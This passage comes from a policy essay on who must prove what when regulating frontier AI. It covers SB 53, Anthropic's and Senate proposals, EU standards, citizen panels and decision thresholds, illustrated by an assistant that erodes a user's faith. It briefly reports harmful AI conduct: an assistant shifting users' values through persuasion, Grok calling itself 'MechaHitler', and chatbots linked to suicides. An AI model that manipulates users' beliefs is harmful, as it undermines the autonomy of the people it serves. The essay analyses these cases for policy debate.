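The numbers are less precise than they look, however. It is easy to count 50 deaths after a disaster, but a regulator who decides before release needs a forecast, and experts' forecasts of AI disasters differ widely. The threshold at least ensures that the experts are forecasting the same thing.

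The political argument has some support. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Obernolte and the Democrat Trahan, put their names to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft with a title on frontier AI. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate to demand binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, and Demand Progress Action, a progressive campaign group, both signed the letter, though they would probably disagree about whether Anna's year went well.

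But people who agree about the harm may still disagree about the burden. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that covered much the same disasters as SB 53. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a disaster, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their plans and report problems. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, but the lighter burden in SB 53 probably made that bill easier for companies to accept.

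### Who would have to prove what

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. This is a burden of production, because no official has to find the framework convincing before the model goes on sale. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but has to prove that it occurred. New York also requires safety frameworks and reports on models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

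Anthropic has proposed three different burdens of proof in six months for roughly the same harms. In June 2026 it wanted the government to test models, much as aviation authorities test aircraft, and to block those that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the risks to be tested as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's proposal with a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release.

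The draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October was much gentler. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it *imminently* risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The numbers resemble California's, but a risk can be foreseeable and material for years before it is imminent. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would examine the company and its models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. The government would carry the burden of persuasion but would not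 depend on the company to volunteer the evidence.

The evaluators' independence therefore matters a great deal. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a system for assigning them, so that companies could not choose lenient ones. Under the October draft, the company could pay its evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence.

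Anthropic's chief executive went further again at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. As the technology commentator Michael Parekh explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), the government could stop a training run as well as a release, and a qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, because the agency could act even if no disaster was imminent. Once a model reached the set level, the developer would in practice have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

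Senators had meanwhile been discussing an intermediate plan. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate reasonable precautions, and that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The company would presumably lose sales while it waited for a ruling, whereas under Anthropic's October draft the government has to go to court to stop a release.

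Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, developers would need the agency's permission to work on advanced AI after the pause.

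| Proposal | Who must show what | To whom | Harms covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish risk frameworks and report incidents; the state must prove any violation | The public and state officials; a court, if the state sues | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | In force since January 2026 |
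| Anthropic's October draft | The Commerce Department must show an imminent risk | A federal judge | Similar numbers, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | A company's draft, shown to lawmakers |
| Senate talks | Developers must show reasonable precautions | The commerce secretary, with a challenge in federal court | Catastrophic risks | No text published when the terms leaked; talks at a standstill in late September |
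| Amodei's November plan | Developers must in effect show that safeguards match capabilities | A government agency or testers it licenses | Biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | An outline in an essay |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers need permission for advanced AI; no proof would be enough for superintelligence | A new federal department | Human disempowerment and other dangerous capabilities | Before the House, not law; lapses in January unless passed |

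Suppose testers find that a new model gives beginners real help with a dangerous virus, and they estimate a 5 per cent chance that this leads to more than 50 deaths within a year. Under SB 53, the company describes the risk in its report and may release the model. Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a 5 per cent chance counts as imminent, and might well fail. Under the Senate version, the outcome depends on whether the company's precautions were reasonable. Amodei's agency would probably hold the model back until the safeguards improved, and under the Sanders–Casar bill the company would need permission to develop it at all. The burden of proof decides the case, which is appropriate because everyone agrees that the deaths would be terrible and only the facts are in doubt.

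None of the four federal proposals is close to becoming law. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote the Republican negotiator, Ted Cruz, as saying that the parties did not yet agree on a bill. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill will have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. A short list of harms gives the parties a common subject, but they can still disagree about who should run the tests and who should be able to stop a release.

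### What falls below the thresholds

Anna's loss of faith meets none of these thresholds. Nobody died or lost property, and the assistant remained under the company's control. The same would be true if ten million people had her experience, because SB 53 counts deaths, injuries and property damage.

The thresholds also exclude some harms that nobody disputes. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in a year, one at a time, no single incident would come near 50 deaths. The definitions therefore select harms by size and cause as well as by agreement, so "harms that everyone recognises" describes them only loosely. A defender can answer that courts deal with individual deaths, as the states suing OpenAI are asking them to do. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that states should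 be free to go further in most areas. Keeping liability in place helps bereaved families more than Anna, because product liability law generally does not count a change of values as damage.

The Sanders–Casar bill might unintentionally cover Anna's assistant. Its sponsors define superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that could include assistants people already use. The bill would then keep Anna from using hers because of its capabilities, regardless of its effect on her faith. Wilkins reports that the head of the new department would also have full authority to define "advanced" AI, discretion that a short list of harms is supposed to prevent.

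Laws to protect children come closer to addressing value corruption. California's SB 243, also of 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them, and remind them every three hours that they should take a break and are not talking to a person. Most of these rules concern harms that nearly every parent recognises. The reminders might weaken a chatbot's influence over a child's values, but the operator doesn't have to show that they do.

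Another California bill that year, AB 1064, would have gone further. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably do any of several things, including validating a child's beliefs at the expense of the facts or the child's safety. Newsom vetoed it, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors. Even the bill's rule on validation was aimed at flattery, so an assistant that gave a devout 15-year-old accurate answers about the gospels would probably not have violated it.

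A ban based on age is simpler. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of October 2025, would forbid companies to provide AI companions to minors. Companions would then have no influence on children, so nobody would need to define what counts as corrupting a child's values. Legislators can do this because the law already leaves much of a child's moral upbringing to parents, although parents may disagree, as the priest and the sister do. No one has that authority over Anna, who is in her forties.

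### Whether solving the visible problems makes matters worse

The main objection to the short list comes from an argument about AI safety research. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a release while it looks unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow the release. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, which brings forward the release of very powerful AI and leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

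Suppose safeguards against biological misuse will be ready in 2029, and researchers will learn how to stop assistants from corrupting values in 2033. If regulators require protection only against biological misuse, they approve the system in 2029, and people use it for four years before anyone can prevent the corruption. If extra funding produces the safeguards by 2027, that period grows to six years. If regulators require protection against both risks, they approve the system in 2033, and finishing the safeguards early does no harm.

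Commenters on the essay doubted that visible problems delay releases. One recalled that in 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The commenter added that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week later. If leaders don't wait for solutions, solving a visible problem makes the system safer without speeding up its release. Wei Dai replied that the argument still applies to any problems that do delay release.

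That reply matters for legislation, because a law can delay a release over a problem that otherwise wouldn't delay it. SB 53 doesn't require a company to solve any problem before releasing a model, so the objection has little force there. Under Amodei's plan, an agency would hold a model back until its safeguards were adequate, so better safeguards would bring the release forward. The objection therefore becomes stronger as the law becomes stricter about the harms on its list.

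Another commenter gave improving the *model spec*, the document describing how a model should behave, as an example of useful work that would not speed anything up. A better spec improves the model, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a release because the spec was mediocre. This is encouraging for Anna, since a model spec is one place where a company decides how its assistant should answer questions about God.

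Wei Dai anticipated the further reply, which he attributed to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that some visible problems have to be solved before the hidden ones can be. For example, researchers who train today's models on human ratings may learn what they need to oversee much more capable models later. Wei Dai questioned how much the later work depends on the earlier, and asked whether it would be safer to work on even less visible problems. One commenter who shared much of his outlook thought that rating-based training had made the hidden problems worse. That is plausible for hidden problems involving values, because a model that learns to please its raters may also become more persuasive.

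None of this is a good reason to leave the biological safeguards unfinished. If Wei Dai is right, it would be better to lengthen the list by helping officials understand what is missing from it. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he admits to feeling somewhat hopeless about doing so, even with the greatest plausible effort, and notes that many of the problems are philosophical.

Value corruption is also difficult because officials can fully understand the priest's complaint and still side with the sister. Making the problem more legible would help officials notice the parts they overlook, such as persuasion by a well-meaning assistant, but it wouldn't put Anna's loss of faith on a list of undisputed harms.

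### Monitoring after release

Supporters of the short list can reply that a regulator could monitor users after release, as Stevens suggested for workers exposed to benzene, and that the company could then correct the assistant. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay observed that software firms have worked this way ever since they moved from selling discs to running programs on their own servers. They treat users as early testers and fix faults with an update. (The commenter gave this as a reason why companies release systems too soon.)

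Monitoring can begin without an agreed definition of harm. Anthropic's June framework would make developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and a legislature could require each report to include a survey of how users' moral and religious attitudes had changed. Developers would have to publish the figures but not prove that the changes were good. The priest and the sister could both support that rule, since each would expect the figures to help their side.

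Part of that work has to come before release, to provide a baseline for comparison. Somebody also needs the power to act on the results. Under a law that lets officials intervene only over mass deaths or huge losses, a regulator who learned that a million people had stopped praying could do no more than publish the finding.

A related suggestion in the discussion was that many philosophical problems could wait until after very capable AI exists, provided that the AI accepts correction. But someone must then decide when to correct it and in which direction. As another commenter pointed out, this moves the problem from the AI to whoever controls it.

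A staged release would address some of these difficulties. The company could offer the assistant to 5 per cent of applicants, chosen at random, and compare them with people still on the waiting list before it admitted more. But the regulator would have to specify, before the first stage began, which results should stop the company from going on to the second.

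## Settle the criterion first

A regulator who must say in advance which results would halt a staged release has to decide what counts as a bad result. On one view, that decision comes before any argument about the burden of proof, because nobody can meet or fail to meet a burden until someone has defined what the evidence is supposed to show. Some supporters of this view want a public body to choose the criterion by an open procedure. Others doubt that anyone could choose well yet and would rather wait.

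### How a technical standard becomes the default

The European Union already uses a procedure of this kind. Since 1985 it has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission explained how this works for the AI Act in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard covering part of the law, such as risk management, and a joint committee of experts drafts it. The Commission checks the draft against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities treat its system as meeting that part of the law.

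If a company follows the standard, anyone who thinks its system breaks the law anyway has to prove it. A company may instead interpret the law for itself, but then it has to defend its interpretation. So whoever writes the standard largely decides who has to prove what, although no legislator voted on the text.

Suppose a law forbids assistants to corrupt their users' values, and a committee writes a standard to make this precise. The standard measures how important religion is to people on a scale from 0 to 1, and requires that in a trial the average change among users exceed the change among people without the assistant by no more than 0.1. If the difference for Anna's assistant was 0.08, the company would be presumed to comply, and her priest would have to prove that the assistant corrupted her. Under a limit of 0.05, the company would have to justify itself instead. The committee could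 not determine from a trial which limit to choose.

No such standard exists, and the ones the Commission did ask for are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems. The first of these standards, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Partly because of the delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission has not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models, the kind that would run Anna's assistant. It refers companies to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic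 than real and concludes that Brussels only gained time.

### Whether a technical committee can define fairness

A committee that sets a strength standard for bicycle helmets doesn't have to debate whether a fractured skull is a harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that precise standards would be hard to write for nonphysical harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, had never before been used to show that a product respects fundamental rights.

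Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, argue that technical committees lack the standing to answer moral questions, such as which biases are acceptable. Industry has great influence over the committees, and people without technical training can hardly take part. Laux and colleagues also doubt that the committees would try. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was planning a standard on social responsibility, its own advisers said it lacked "the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations". ISO published guidance that nobody may use for certification. Its management standard for AI, published in December 2023, does allow certification. That standard requires a company to assess risks and set policies but leaves the ethical choices to the company.

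An empty standard is dangerous if systems that meet it are presumed to comply with the law, because a company could choose its own definition of fairness, complete the prescribed paperwork and leave everyone else to prove that its system is unfair. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes this hard to avoid, because under it a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee can do both when it sets a standard for the strength of a helmet, but when the law merely requires a system to be "fair", any test clear enough to apply interprets the law.

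Laux and colleagues propose *ethical disclosure by default*. Standards would require every company to run a minimum set of tests, keep prescribed records and publish the results, but would leave the moral thresholds to people with the authority to decide in a particular setting. A hospital's ethics committee, for instance, could compare how often two triage systems miss emergencies among older and younger patients, and decide which system it can accept. The company would carry a burden of production but would no longer set its own test.

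This suits a hospital better than it suits Anna. A hospital has a committee that can decide for everyone who works there, but Anna uses the assistant at home, and her parish has no authority over her phone. Disclosure might still have helped her in January. If the company had had to publish how often devout users stopped practising, she could have chosen another assistant.

A technical committee may also end up deciding how much risk is tolerable, because the law does not assign that decision to anyone. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, examined a draft of the Act that required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" and required any remaining risk to be one that "is judged acceptable". The draft did not specify who judges. It also seemed to rule out considering cost, as the Commission had once insisted for medical devices. Some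 consultants responded by advising device makers to put their cost calculations in a separate document.

No company can reduce risk forever, so in practice companies stop once they meet the standard or match common industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather use the British test of reasonable practicability, with regulators and affected groups helping to decide what is reasonable. The final Act requires companies to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, but still does not specify who decides whether they have done enough.

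It is hard to find out who sits on the AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate it. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half the experts. But the Commission has no record of who employs the experts, and the committee's code of conduct limits what members can reveal about one another's affiliations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that civil society groups are also kept out because the process is complex and takes too much time. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting, but none of them would be an obvious advocate for Anna's priest.

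The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the drafting more transparent. More transparency would help people detect capture by industry, but it wouldn't give engineers the authority to define a moral term.

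### Private certifiers in California

California considered giving private bodies a more powerful role. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the effect as civil immunity for harms caused by a certified system, while the law firm Pillsbury describes it as an affirmative defence against certain claims. A defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, but here the company might have needed to do little more than produce its certificate.

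The certifiers had to be financially independent, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. Financial independence would make it harder for a company to buy a favourable opinion, but it would not necessarily stop the company from looking for the certifier with the easiest test.

Rival certifiers do less damage when a certificate only informs people. Several Jewish organisations certify food as kosher under stricter or looser rules, and shoppers choose the one they trust. Similarly, a diocese could use the priest's definition of corruption to certify AI assistants and a humanist society could use the sister's, and no legislature would have to choose between them. But if the certificates also blocked lawsuits, a family could lose its case because of a definition it had never accepted.

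The legislature later rewrote the bill. Under the new version, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, a new state commission would designate "independent verification organizations", which could be companies, nonprofits, academic consortia or partnerships. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* lists it as enacted. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes it as a framework for independent assessment of safety risks. Even with a public commission to designate the certifiers, someone still has to decide what they should assess.

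### Citizens choose the precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a procedure for deciding how governments should treat animals, and perhaps AI systems, that may or may not be *sentient*, meaning capable of feelings such as pain. Here too, people disagree about the test. Experts mark out the range of reasonable disagreement and identify *sentience candidates*, without having to agree on whether a crab, for example, feels pain. A crab is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to help people design precautions.

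A panel of randomly selected citizens then decides which precautions are proportionate. They ask whether each is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with their other judgments. Birch is especially cautious about evidence of feeling in AI, because a language model trained on human writing can imitate the signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything. He also wants regulation to anticipate risks beyond those that current systems pose.

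For Anna's assistant, the experts would probably report that both the priest's view and the sister's are reasonable. The panel could then ask what to do given that either might be right, without choosing between them. It might forbid notifications at the hour of evening prayer and make the company warn new users that long conversations can change people's beliefs. Those measures would burden the sister very little and would address some of the priest's concerns. A refusal to certify would be harder to defend as reasonably necessary.

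This is the most promising way around the dispute, but it doesn't avoid the criterion altogether. People who disagree about crabs mostly agree that pain would be bad for a crab, but are unsure whether crabs feel any. In Anna's case, everyone knows that her values changed, and the dispute is about whether the change harmed her. To decide whether a warning is an adequate precaution, the panel needs some idea of how bad it is to lose one's faith, and its members would have to settle that by voting.

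### Whether panels give stable and representative answers

A panel's vote is more useful if a second panel would vote the same way and the wider public would agree. There is little evidence on whether either holds for AI questions. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making*, ran two British citizens' juries of 18 people for five days each. The jurors compared more accurate AI systems with ones that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, but elsewhere they gave explanations equal or greater weight. This suggests that people without technical training can handle such questions and distinguish between settings, but 36 people are too few to show that another 36 would favour accuracy in the same settings.

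A larger exercise had a different weakness. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, so the participants weren't simply endorsing the company's views. But the organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, such as one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving these out helps find common ground, but it would also exclude Anna's case.

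Better evidence on divisive moral questions comes from outside AI. In 2017, 64 per cent of those voting in an Irish citizens' assembly wanted to allow abortion for any reason. The following year, 66 per cent of voters in a referendum agreed to repeal the constitutional ban. British Columbia's results were less encouraging. A citizens' assembly recommended a new voting system almost unanimously in 2004, and 58 per cent of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60 per cent required. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 per cent.

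Even a representative panel can settle on a view that later generations consider wrong. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a model which records only people's preferences cannot distinguish the rejection of slavery from an arbitrary change of taste. In 1800, a standard that limited changes in moral outlook would have counted an abolitionist assistant as a corrupting influence. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to represent people's values together with the reasons for them. That might help separate a change someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation or outside pressure. They acknowledge that most of this work is still theoretical, and that democratic feedback takes years or decades while technology changes faster.

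A legislature could limit the damage by making each standard expire after, say, three years, so that someone has to defend it again. But some of the people deciding whether to renew it will have spent those three years talking to the assistant, which may have influenced what they count as harm.

### Waiting until someone knows the answer

If a procedure can fix the wrong definition, it may be better not to fix one until people understand the question. The best-known case for this comes from Wei Dai, who calls it the *argument from philosophical difficulty*. A good long-term future seems to depend on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and Wei Dai knew of only five ways in which AI might turn out well in that respect:

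- People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- AI learns to reason about philosophy from humans.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and people reflect for thousands or millions of years.
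- AI accepts correction from its users, and enough of them care about philosophy to reach good answers eventually.

Each of these looks hard to achieve when companies compete and governments struggle to cooperate. The argument supports delay, because the first two scenarios depend on philosophical work that is far from finished. However, Wei Dai did not conclude that AI should slow down, and the halt in the fourth scenario comes only after AI exists.

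One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Wei Dai answered that failing to find an easy route after a long search is evidence that the problem is hard. Another commenter asked whether humanity needs complete answers or only answers good enough for a pretty good future. Wei Dai conceded a significant chance that people will get lucky and good enough answers won't be so hard to find, but thought it unwise to count on this. The second objection is stronger for certification. To license an assistant for three years, a regulator needs a definition that is unlikely to lead to irreparable harm in that time, not a final theory of value.

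The most important reply is that AI may help answer the questions. Rohin Shah suggested that overseers and an AI that accepts correction could work on philosophy together. The AI could hold back questions that might corrupt its overseers until they had a theory of value corruption. Shah saw no strong reason to expect AI to be relatively worse at philosophy than people, since there is plenty of philosophical writing to learn from.

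Wei Dai replied that experiments can show engineers they are wrong, but philosophers have no comparable test. Companies may also spend more on technical ability because customers want it. Even if an AI seemed to be helping with philosophy, people might not be able to tell whether it was pushing them "off the rails". Shah accepted that it was risky to assume AI would develop philosophical ability when nobody understands how humans did. He also qualified his own optimism. Philosophical progress seems to have improved the world over the past few centuries, but he noted that people whose values had been corrupted along the way would think so too.

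The disagreement is mainly about whether people can check the assistant's answers. An assistant can already set out the arguments on both sides of Anna's case and point out where the priest or the sister is inconsistent, and both of them can check that work. But if the assistant recommended a definition of value corruption, the regulator would have to trust its moral judgment, even though the definition is supposed to help decide whether such systems deserve that trust.

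### Who benefits from the wait

A regulator that waits for an agreed criterion still has to choose a default in the meantime, and the losing side can't change the result with evidence. If the regulator issues no certificates, the company loses. That is harsher than licensing, under which a good enough trial could win approval. If the regulator leaves assistants on the market, the priest loses.

Wei Dai had a reason to think the second kind of waiting especially risky. One of his proposed remedies would have AI consult idealised versions of people, so that it could undo any corruption of their values. But he expected that corruption which happened before the AI adopted this method would probably never be reversed. A ban has costs that nobody can reverse either. The young man whom the assistant would have talked out of violence may not be able to wait for philosophers to agree. (Delay can also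 be worth something because it keeps options open.)

The EU's experience shows that a delay in choosing a test can easily favour one side. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules by more than a year, so companies that expect the rules to be expensive have less reason to hurry the committee. That incentive could reverse if the rules take effect in December 2027 and the standards still aren't ready, because companies would then have to interpret the law themselves and defend their interpretations without a presumption of conformity.

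## Which mistake costs more

Any default that applies while the definition of harm is unsettled will sometimes give the wrong result. The regulator may approve an assistant that harms people (a *wrongful approval*) or refuse one that doesn't (a *wrongful refusal*). Supporters of licensing mostly fear wrongful approvals, while people who follow Mill or Thierer mostly fear wrongful refusals. If they could agree on how bad each mistake is, they could work out how much doubt should block a certificate.

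### The probability at which to refuse

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant does harm. Let *H* be the cost of a wrongful approval and *B* the cost of a wrongful refusal, meaning the benefits that people miss. A correct decision costs nothing. The expected cost of approving is then *pH*, and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*)*B*. The regulator should refuse when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

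*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If a wrongful approval is as bad as a wrongful refusal, the regulator should refuse once harm is more likely than not. If a wrongful approval is nine times as bad, the regulator should refuse once the probability of harm passes 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

A standard of proof therefore implies a view about how bad each mistake is compared with the other. If a developer must show with 90 per cent probability that a system is safe, the regulator refuses any system with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm. If the regulator must instead show with 90 per cent probability that the system is harmful, it approves any system with less than a 90 per cent chance of harm, which makes sense only if a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful approval. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent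 person suffer, and on that ratio a jury should convict only when it is more than 10/11 (about 91 per cent) sure of guilt. Some of the thresholds that Wasil and colleagues offered as illustrations imply a much larger ratio. To refuse a system over a 1 in 10,000 chance of a widespread increase in discrimination, a regulator must think a wrongful approval 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

Someone still has to supply *p*, and the burden of proof decides who must pay for the studies that estimate it.

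### Costs measured in one unit

This calculation works best in medicine. American regulators conventionally accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck, whatever disease it is for. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the chance that would do patients the least overall harm for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which has no good treatment, it was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual rule is slightly too lax.

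Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version of the paper. They rate the harm of giving a patient a useless drug with side effects at 0.07, on a scale where death is 1. They set the harm of withholding a drug that works equal to the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. These severities combine deaths with *disability weights*, which express how much health a condition takes away. The weight is 0.005 for mild anaemia and 0.519 for the last phase of cancer without medication. By the threshold formula, a regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer unless it is more than 91 per cent likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, the limit is 42 per cent.

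The exact figures depend on Montazerhodjat and Lo's simplifying assumptions that every drug either has a fixed benefit or has side effects and no benefit, that the two are equally likely before the trial, and that side effects do the same harm whatever the disease. Their general result doesn't depend on these assumptions, and it applies to AI. A regulator who demands the same strength of proof for a homework helper and for an assistant that talks to suicidal people will be too strict with one or too lax with the other.

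They also run the calculation backwards and find that the usual 2.5 per cent rule would suit a rare and fairly mild disease, with fewer than 25,000 patients and a severity of at most 0.04. Anyone could do the same for a proposed AI rule, and its supporters would then have to say whether they accept what it implies about how bad each kind of mistake is.

But ceasing to pray has no disability weight. A survey that averaged the priest's answer with the sister's would produce a figure that neither believes.

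### When the definition of harm is uncertain too

Philosophers use the term *moral uncertainty* for doubt about which ethical view is right, as opposed to doubt about the facts. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people should treat it much as they treat other uncertainty, by giving each view a *credence*, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and weighing the options accordingly. A regulator could do the same with rival definitions of harm. Suppose that it takes three of them seriously, and that a wrongful refusal costs 1 under each:

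| Definition | What counts as harm | Credence | Probability of harm | Cost of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Moving users' values far from where they would otherwise have gone | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Manipulation | Changing users' values by covert techniques | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Liberty | No change in an adult's values counts as harm | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

To find the expected cost of approving, the regulator multiplies the credence, the probability and the cost in each row and adds the results:

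(0.3 × 0.8 × 2) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 10) + (0.2 × 0 × 0) = 0.48 + 0.50 + 0 = 0.98

The expected cost of refusing uses the probability that the assistant is harmless under each definition:

(0.3 × 0.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.9 × 1) + (0.2 × 1 × 1) = 0.06 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.71

Refusing costs less, so the regulator refuses. The next year the agency has a new head who, influenced by Mill, holds credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Approving costs 0.32 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.62, and refusing costs 0.04 + 0.27 + 0.50 = 0.81. The agency therefore approves the assistant, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

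Evidence can still change the result. If an audit had shown for certain that the assistant never manipulates anyone, then under the original credences the cost of approving would have fallen to 0.48 and the cost of refusing would have risen to 0.76, so the company would have got its certificate. An ordinary burden of proof can therefore be useful here, because it makes the company pay for the audit. But if the regulator's credence in the distance definition had been above about 0.42, even a perfect audit of manipulation would not have been enough.

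A company that disputes the regulator's estimate of *p* can commission a better study, but it has no comparable way to show that a credence of 0.3 in the distance definition is too high. The regulator can give reasons for its credence, and a court can check that it did, but neither has an agreed test for how confident an official should be in a moral view. The calculation is most useful for showing people exactly which number they disagree about.

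### Whether the costs can be added

Adding up the rows assumes that a cost of 2 under one definition is in the same unit as a cost of 10 under another. Critics doubt that rival ethical views share a unit. The priest and the sister each have a rough sense of which changes are worse, but neither view includes a rate for converting its costs into the other's. The choice of rate can decide the case. If the new agency head had put the cost under the distance definition at 10 instead of 2, approving would have cost 1.90 and she would have refused.

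A believer might go further and treat the loss as infinite, because Anna's salvation is at stake. A regulator who gives that view any credence above zero must then refuse certification, however confident they are in the other views. A missionary from another faith could claim that leaving Anna where she was would also be an infinite loss, and the calculation would then have no answer.

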